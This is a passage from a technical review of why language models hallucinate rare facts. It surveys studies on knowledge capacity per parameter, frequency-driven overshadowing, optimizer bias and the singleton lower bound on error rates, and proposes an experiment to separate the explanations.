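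Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise hallucinations, either from the finished answer or from the model's internal state. Larger models made fewer errors, but the detectors were worse at distinguishing those errors from correct answers.

The study is good evidence that size helps a model memorise a fixed set of facts, but it does not compare common facts with rare ones, since every fact appeared equally often. Hron and colleagues also didn't check whether the wrong answers were common elsewhere in the graph.

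### Bits of knowledge per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The values were random, so a model could not infer one person's birth city from another's. Most of the models used a version of the GPT-2 design and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters.

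They converted the models' predictions into bits. With 200 equally likely birth cities, naming the right one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In simplified form,

bits stored for a value = log₂(number of possible values) − loss in bits

A model that always gives the right city a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, so it has stored about 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Models therefore used their parameters less efficiently when facts were rarer, although within each run every fact was equally rare. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* notes that Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

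Mixture-of-experts models stored nearly as much as ordinary ones. A version with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters on each token, but its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. This fits the evidence from open models that total size predicts factual recall better than the number of parameters used per token.

Other text in the training set had a much larger effect. When seven of every eight training tokens were "junk" and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks its source, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. How much a model learns about a rare fact therefore depends on the rest of the training text as well as the model's size.

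#### A worked example

A person's attributes in this dataset take 47.6 bits, ignoring the name:

- gender: 1 bit
- birth date: 16.0 bits
- birth city: 7.6 bits
- university: 8.2 bits
- major: 6.6 bits
- employer: 8.0 bits

The working city adds nothing because the employer determines it. The listed figures add up to slightly less than 47.6 because of rounding.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters holds 200 million bits, enough to store the facts about roughly 4.2 million people. If each fact appears only 100 times in training, that falls to about 2.1 million people.

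Now suppose the training set contains 10 million people, whose information takes up 476 million bits. The model can store at most 42% of it. If some people appear more often than others, the model lowers its training loss most by storing the common ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found nearly perfect accuracy when the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so a model with about 265 million parameters should be able to store everyone.

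A shortage of capacity can also produce frequency-driven errors. Suppose 30% of the people were born in one city and the smaller model has stored the birth cities of 42% of all the people. For the other 58%, its best guess is the common city, which is wrong 70% of the time, so it would wrongly give that city for about 41% of all the people (0.58 × 0.70). The larger model would make almost none of these errors.

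Real models can probably store far fewer such facts than this calculation suggests. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity.

### Capacity for real facts

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of 20 million to 500 million parameters on real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as a company's founding date or legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still memorising at least 95% of them.

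Capacity grew in proportion to model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters outside the vocabulary also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity rose with more passes and levelled off at around 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorise almost nothing to this standard. When the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated limit, it could not memorise them all even after 3,000 passes.

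By extrapolation, a model would need a trillion parameters (about 67 per fact) and 100 training passes to memorise all 15 billion facts in Wikidata. Kimi-K3.1-Pro is already almost three times that size, but its parameters are also needed for everything else in its training text, and that text is unlikely to repeat every Wikidata fact 100 times.

Lu and colleagues also trained models on two kinds of fact at different frequencies. The more frequent kind was memorised better and left less capacity for the other. The order of training mattered even more. One model memorised 20.9% of company longitudes when trained only on those, but none remained after further training on who wrote which books. A rare fact that appears only early in training could disappear in the same way.

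### Disagreement about the linear rule

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that the earlier studies underestimated capacity by training too briefly and tuning their settings too little. They trained one-layer models on 45 to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 passes, and searched for the smallest model that memorised every fact. The required width (the length of the list of numbers representing each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

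This does not mean that a model can hold exponentially more facts per parameter. Each subject, relation and object in these experiments has its own row in a table of parameters, and the table grows with the number of facts. A parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information, so the total number of parameters must still grow at least in proportion to the amount of random information. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), capacity again grew in proportion to parameter count, and larger models memorised faster even when the data had no statistical structure.

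Basareh and colleagues found similar scaling when some facts were much more common than others, which is the more useful result for rare facts. Even the rarest fact appeared in every pass, so it could appear up to 40,000 times during training. Unequal frequencies need not leave permanent gaps in what a model learns if the rarest facts appear often enough, but few rare facts in ordinary training text appear nearly that often.

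### Rare material mixed into web text

Gu and colleagues showed that a model can have ample capacity to store a set of facts and still learn almost none of them. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. In one experiment, they fixed the mixing ratio r, the share of the training text that comes from the biographies, and varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%. The critical size was smaller when r was larger.

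Accuracy made a similar jump when r increased at a fixed model size. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at r = 0.3 and about 80% at r = 0.4.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At r = 0.2, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing. The biographies contain about 47 bits each, or 15 million bits in total, which is roughly a tenth of what a model this size could store under the 2-bit rule.

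Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model fills its limited capacity with whatever reduces its training loss most. It stores common patterns in web text first. Each further pattern reduces the loss by less, so a large enough model eventually reduces its loss more by storing a biography than by storing another web-text pattern. They used the rate at which web-text loss falls with model size to predict that the frequency a fact needs to be learned should fall in proportion to size^(−1.28), close to the exponent of −1.15 they measured.

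If this is right, rare facts compete with the entire training text for capacity, even when no single wrong answer competes with the right one. A fact's absolute number of mentions then does not by itself predict whether a model learns it, contrary to the simplest version of the coverage gap explanation. But a larger model still learns facts that a smaller one misses, as that explanation predicts.

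The knapsack account also predicts that removing some facts can help a model learn the rest. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies under the mixing ratios that preserved its general abilities. When the researchers kept only 56% of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, accuracy on the whole original set, including the people they had removed, rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. According to *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), other recent work has also found that pruning data can make better use of limited capacity.

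There is some evidence of the same pattern in ordinary models. Gu and colleagues estimated how popular a PopQA subject had to be for a model to reach 60% accuracy. The threshold was generally lower for larger models within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families. This evidence is weaker than that from the biography experiments because the slopes differed between families and they measured popularity by page views.

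#### Why small models forget rare examples

In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested another explanation for the advantage of larger models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of web text, to which they added examples of two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition. They varied the frequency of these examples from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also did well on new examples.

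The timing of the examples mattered as well as their number. Models did worse when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch. Smaller models forgot more between insertions. Parameter updates from ordinary text often aligned with the direction that mattered for the rare task in the 20-million-parameter model, but were almost unrelated to it in the 1-billion-parameter model.

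Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that a larger model learns common material well enough that the updates from it become weak and no longer erase what the model has learned from rare examples. This is nearly the opposite of the compression account of overshadowing, in which larger models merge rare statements into common ones. The invented tasks were rules rather than isolated facts, so the experiment doesn't directly show that larger models remember individual rare facts for longer.

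### Why the overshadowing results differ

The table compares the main studies of facts with the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Largest model | Appearances of each fact | Common answer attached to shared wording | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hron and colleagues | 1.61B | 1–200 | Not by design | Fewer errors |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 0.5B | 100 or 1,000 | No | Store more |
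| Lu and colleagues | 0.5B | Up to 3,000 | Not by design | Store more |
| Gu and colleagues | 6.9B | Up to about 3,000 | No | Learn rarer facts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13B | 40 | Yes | More overshadowing |

The number of passes could explain the opposite results. Forty appearances is far fewer than the 1,000 that models needed to reach full capacity in two of the studies, although the number needed depends on the data and training settings. Zhang and colleagues also used the same learning rate (the size of each parameter update) of 0.00001 for every model, while Hron and colleagues adjusted it to model size, using 0.00047 for 113 million parameters and 0.00011 for 1.61 billion. The single low rate was probably further from the best setting for the small models than for the large ones, which may have slowed the small models in learning even the common pattern.

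Capacity could explain why size did not help in the overshadowing experiments. In the knowledge-graph study, larger models eased a severe shortage of capacity. In the overshadowing experiments, even Pythia-160M had more than 1,000 parameters for each synthetic statement, and about 80,000 for each statement in a natural-language task. With that much capacity, a larger model has little to gain from extra storage, and size may mainly change how quickly it learns and how readily it generalises.

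Both results could be correct because the prompts differ in how much wording they share with other facts. A question about a particular album contains a name that identifies its tracks, whereas the overshadowing prompts begin with words that usually lead to the wrong answer. Larger models might store more separate facts and still be more easily misled by shared wording. The capacity studies did not measure such errors, so they could not have detected this.

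The number of passes looks like the best of the three explanations. Huang, Yan and colleagues kept the shared wording and trained for longer, and overshadowing disappeared sooner in larger models. But they used small datasets without web text, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when rare facts compete for limited capacity.

### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would combine the web text used by Gu and colleagues with the competing answers used by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers could train models with 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 10 billion parameters from scratch on the same 250 billion tokens, in the same order. They would use the same batch size for all models and tune the learning rate for each size. They would train each size three times, for a total of 15 runs.

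About 2% of the text would consist of invented facts, grouped in sets. Each set would contain one rare statement and 1, 10 or 100 others that use its wording but share a different answer, the common one. Every statement would appear 10, 100 or 1,000 times, in different phrasings. The nine combinations would vary the imbalance ratio and the absolute number of mentions separately, with 1,000 sets for each combination. If a model gave the common answer to 30% of rare questions, the standard error from the number of questions would be about 1.4 percentage points.

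Each set would have a matching control set in which the other statements have different answers from one another. The rare fact would be just as rare and have just as much text around it, but no single answer would dominate. At 20 tokens per statement, the sets and controls would total about 5 billion tokens.

The key measure would be the extra error caused by the common answer:

extra error = error rate with a common answer − error rate in the control sets

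Researchers would track this throughout training and also compare models at points where they do equally well on the control facts, so that a difference in learning speed is not mistaken for a difference in bias. They would report how often each model gives the common answer, and repeat the analysis on rare facts that the model can complete in their original wording.

If larger models merge rare facts into common ones, the extra error should grow with size, even among models that do equally well on the controls. If the bias is fixed, the extra error should level off above zero and depend mainly on the number of competing statements. If the problem is a gap in stored knowledge, the extra error should approach zero as models become large enough to learn the control facts, and this should happen at smaller sizes when every statement is mentioned more often. This last result would show that competition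 from a common answer delays learning but does not permanently prevent it.

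## Whether the bias is built into likelihood training

Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that likelihood training makes frequency bias permanent rests largely on theory, and the simplest version of that theory suggests otherwise. The training loss is lowest when a model answers both the common and the rare question correctly, so ignoring the difference between them never lowers the loss. But ignoring it raises the loss only slightly, so training tends to correct that mistake late. A separate theorem shows that models trained only by likelihood must produce some falsehoods whatever their size, mainly about facts that never appear in their training text.

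### The cost of ignoring a rare condition

For a given prompt, let p be the true probabilities of the possible answers and q the model's probabilities. The average training loss is

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that remains even when a model's probabilities equal the true ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. When the prompt determines the answer, H(p) is zero and the loss is lowest for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 100%. This holds even for rare prompts, as long as they occur in the training text.

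Suppose that 100 training statements have the answer A, one has the answer B, and a single word shows which is right. A model that ignores this word can do no better than give A a probability of 100/101 and B a probability of 1/101. Its total loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), is

−100 ln(100/101) − ln(1/101) ≈ 1.0 + 4.6 = 5.6

A model that used the word could reduce this to zero. The table shows the avoidable loss when there is one rare statement and 10, 100 or 1,000 common ones.

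| Imbalance ratio | Total avoidable loss | Avoidable loss per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 3.35 | 0.305 |
| 100:1 | 5.61 | 0.056 |
| 1,000:1 | 7.91 | 0.008 |

Learning the common answer reduces the loss far more than learning the exception. If there are 1,000 possible answers and an untrained model considers them equally likely, its loss on the 101 statements is 698 nats. Learning to answer A every time removes 692 of them, and learning the exception removes the remaining 5.6. The exception is therefore usually the first thing a model fails to learn when it is short of capacity or training time.

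Training also slows down once the model has learned the common answer. Each of the 100 common statements then slightly lowers the probability of B, the rare answer, and the rare statement raises it by as much as all the common ones combined. These effects cancel in the parts of the network that respond only to the shared wording, so the model can improve further only by using the words that distinguish the statements.

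In the overshadowing experiments, errors rose with the imbalance ratio although the number of rare statements stayed the same. The middle column of the table shows that storing one exception reduces the total loss more at 100:1 than at 10:1, so a shortage of capacity would not by itself explain the rise. Slow learning would explain it, and those models had plenty of spare capacity.

#### What this predicts for larger models

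Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, worked out which facts a model of limited capacity should store to minimise its loss. They assumed that a fact's frequency falls as a power of its rank and found that the best model stores facts roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent. The rank of the rarest fact worth storing grows in proportion to capacity. If frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5, for example, ten times the capacity lets a model store facts about ten times further down the ranking and divides its avoidable loss by about 3.2.

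In their tests on invented biographies, larger models had lower frequency thresholds, as predicted and as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. The theory treats facts as separate items, so it leaves out the shared wording that causes overshadowing. But the same reasoning applies to an exception, which is one more item to store. Likelihood training does not penalize a model for using capacity, so a model with spare capacity gains nothing by merging Istanbul into Dubai. Larger models should therefore overshadow less if they train for long enough, as the Pythia models did in the follow-up by Huang, Yan and colleagues.

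#### When training settles in the wrong place

A model can also stop short of the lowest loss because of the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. This is usually Adam, which divides each update by a running average of the size of recent ones. According to Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, this makes models underestimate how likely rare tokens are. When a rare token appears, it produces a large upward push on its probability, which Adam shrinks because of its size. During the long gap before the token appears again, Adam shrinks the small downward pushes less and less.

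In a simplified version of the problem, Kar derived how far a token's probability settles below its true frequency. The answer depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) / (token frequency × tokens per batch)

where β₂ controls how long Adam's running average lasts. The model gives the token about 77% of its true frequency at κ = 1 and only 3% at κ = 10. A lower learning rate doesn't help, and neither does longer training. In a small language model with β₂ = 0.95, rare tokens typically got about 7% of their true frequency. With β₂ = 0.999 they got about 94%.

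This bias is real and doesn't come from the loss, but it probably explains few factual errors in large models. With 4 million tokens per batch and β₂ = 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens that appear less than once in 80 million. The bias also affects rare tokens, but the answer to a rare question is often a common word like "Istanbul". It is more likely to matter in finetuning with small batches. In the overshadowing experiments, the larger models were trained with much smaller batches, so if this effect occurred there, it would have raised their error rates more than those of the smaller models.

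### The singleton bound

The strongest theoretical case for permanent errors concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published. Kalai and Vempala (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2023) proved a lower limit on how often a model states falsehoods about such facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) extended this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

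The limit depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If a model is calibrated, answers to which it assigns a 30% probability are right about 30% of the time. Here δ is a weaker measure, which compares the total probability the model assigns to its high-probability answers with their total probability in the training data. Likelihood training tends to make δ small because, if it were large, multiplying the probabilities of all those answers by the same factor would lower the loss.

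The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The right answer to each question is random, so other facts give no clue to it.
- All the training data is true.
- The test asks questions as often as the training data does, so it asks about famous people more than obscure ones.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once, giving a singleton rate of 20%. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third is about 1.5, so a well-calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. The bound is much weaker for small datasets, falling below 8% with 1 million statements and the same singleton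 rate.

#### Which facts the bound concerns

The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable on facts missing from the training data, not on facts the model saw only once. Those facts seen once, called singletons, matter because they indicate how much is missing. If 20% of the statements so far concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of the next questions will probably concern people never mentioned. Kalai and Vempala showed that their bound could not be much higher by using an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, including the singletons.

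They also concluded that there is no statistical reason for models to invent things that training text mentions repeatedly, such as published articles. They suggested limited capacity as one possible cause of such errors, which fits the larger Llama 3.1 model's lower rate of unconfirmed references.

The bound doesn't depend on model size, and more parameters can't reveal a birthday that no document gives. But the bound covers all false answers, and those about birthdays aren't driven by frequency because every birthday is equally likely. When some answers are more common than others, as with birth cities, the same lack of information produces frequency-driven errors.

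#### Whether more text removes the limit

New text keeps introducing facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that when frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. But the bound depends on the share of all mentions that come from facts that appear only once, which can be small and can shrink as the dataset grows.

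The hypothetical text at the start of this report, with a million facts on a Zipf curve and about 14.4 million mentions, shows the difference. If we round the counts to whole numbers, a third of the facts appear once, but they account for only 2.3% of the mentions. On a steeper curve, where frequency falls as 1/rank², a hundred times as much text contains only about ten times as many singletons, so the singleton rate falls to a tenth. More text keeps adding facts that appear once, but a growing share of the questions is about facts that appear more often. This is less reassuring for tests like PopQA, which ask about obscure subjects far more often than ordinary text mentions them.

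#### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Some papers treat such theorems as proof that the problem is permanent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines several of them with problems in data and evaluation, and concludes that hallucination is intrinsic to probabilistic language models. Kalai and colleagues instead argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

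Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. Their analysis centers on the innovation rate, the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data. If nothing distinguishes unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, nearly every new statement will be false. For example, if at most one in a million unseen statements is true and 5% of a model's statements are new, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 4.9995% of its statements are false. More training data can't remove these errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

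That assumption is too strong for much of what people ask. A model can infer that someone who lived in Detroit also lived in Michigan, even if no document says so. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on whether statements are true might reduce hallucination while still letting a model say new things. Their experiment provides little evidence about facts, because it used very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and judges decided only whether each output could be a review.

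The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to measure how strongly hallucination depends on singletons and miscalibration, but their estimates varied so much with the type of model, its capacity and the data that they relied only on the direction of the relationship. The bound is therefore a poor predictor of any particular model's error rate.

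### Co-occurrence without a usable fact

The singleton bound concerns missing facts, but a model can also learn a stated fact in a form that it can't use. Zhang, Li and Wu (not the group that studied overshadowing) finetuned models on 20 invented pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One version of the text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other stated it indirectly, for example by giving Copperton and several other cities a colour each and then giving the colour of Andoria's capital, so that no city appeared with Andoria more often than the rest.

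After training on the direct statements, models strongly preferred Copperton to other cities as the ending of "The capital city of Andoria is", but they gave it about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After training on the indirect text, they distinguished the two prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent on simple questions, multiple-choice questions and questions that combine two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

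| Model | Training | Simple | Multiple choice | Two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Direct | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Direct, with reset | 100 | 71.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Indirect | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Direct | 100 | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Direct, with reset | 100 | 67.3 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Indirect | 97.5 | 100 | 91.2 |

The reset rows come from an experiment on where the models store what they learn. When the researchers undid the changes that direct training had made to the middle layers, the models could no longer answer simple questions. Performance on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the layers. The researchers therefore trained a model, restored the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original state and trained it again on the same text. Accuracy rose, probably because the lower layers still had something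 to learn once the co-occurrence shortcut was removed.

The larger model did no better than the smaller one after direct training, and Zhang, Li and Wu conclude that the tendency seems independent of size. The comparison is weak because they adjusted all the parameters of the smaller model but trained the larger one with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. But on real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 77.9% of the questions that combine several facts after direct training, compared with 61.3% for the smaller one, though the larger model had also started ahead.

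More parameters alone would probably not solve this problem. The training text contained no information about what the capital of Andoria was *not*, so the models could minimize the loss just by associating Copperton with the other words in the sentence. Learning the usable fact would not have lowered the loss further. With more varied text, as in the indirect version, the usable fact would give a lower loss than the shortcut. Ordinary pretraining provides such variety for common facts but much less for rare ones, which may be one reason why models store rare facts they fail to recall. However, the experiment did not include a more common wrong answer, so it is only indirect evidence about frequency-driven errors.

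### Three meanings of "fixed"

Researchers who call the bias a fixed property of training could mean that it exists at the optimum of the loss, that it comes from the order in which a model learns, or that it appears when a trained model answers an ambiguous question. Scale affects each of these differently.

The optimum depends on the text, not on the model, and a larger model can get closer to it. Getting closer reduces errors on rare facts that the text always states correctly, but it can increase errors on misconceptions that the text repeats more often than it denies, as with the older models on TruthfulQA.

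Models of every size studied so far seem to learn common patterns first. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn frequent tokens much earlier than rare ones, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that a small model learned broad categories such as animals and plants before finer distinctions. The early preference for co-occurrence need not last. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), co-occurrence counts explained much of what models first learned about linking words to the things they describe, but not their later progress. Scale probably doesn't reverse the order of learning, but it can help a model learn rare facts earlier, so that it learns more of them before training stops.

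An ambiguous question is different because the common answer may be the best one. Someone who asks how many people live in London almost certainly means the city in England, not the one in Ontario. A perfectly trained model would still favour England, and if it always gave its most probable answer, it would never mention Ontario. More parameters would not change this behaviour, which is usually desirable.

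#### Post-training and rewarded abstention

Post-training can change how a model responds when a question is ambiguous or it doesn't know the answer, because it replaces the likelihood objective with other goals. A model can learn to ask which London the user means, or to say that it doesn't know someone's birthday. The overall effect of post-training is less clear. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces the repetition of misconceptions, while Hu and colleagues say the effect of training models on human preferences is still debated.

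One obstacle is that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave none and one gave partial credit at most. They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of "Toronto" would average 0.6 points by guessing under ordinary grading, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points under this rule, so it should abstain. The AA-Omniscience index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which a developer trained a model this way.

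Abstention can remove errors without adding knowledge, but only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. Overshadowing can make a model confident in a wrong answer. The model that ignored the distinguishing word at 100:1 gave A a probability of 99%. That confidence is calibrated on average, since A is right for 100 of the 101 statements. But on the one rare question, the model is always wrong, and its confidence is still well above a 90% threshold. Rewarding abstention would not prevent this error unless post-training also taught the model to use the distinguishing word.
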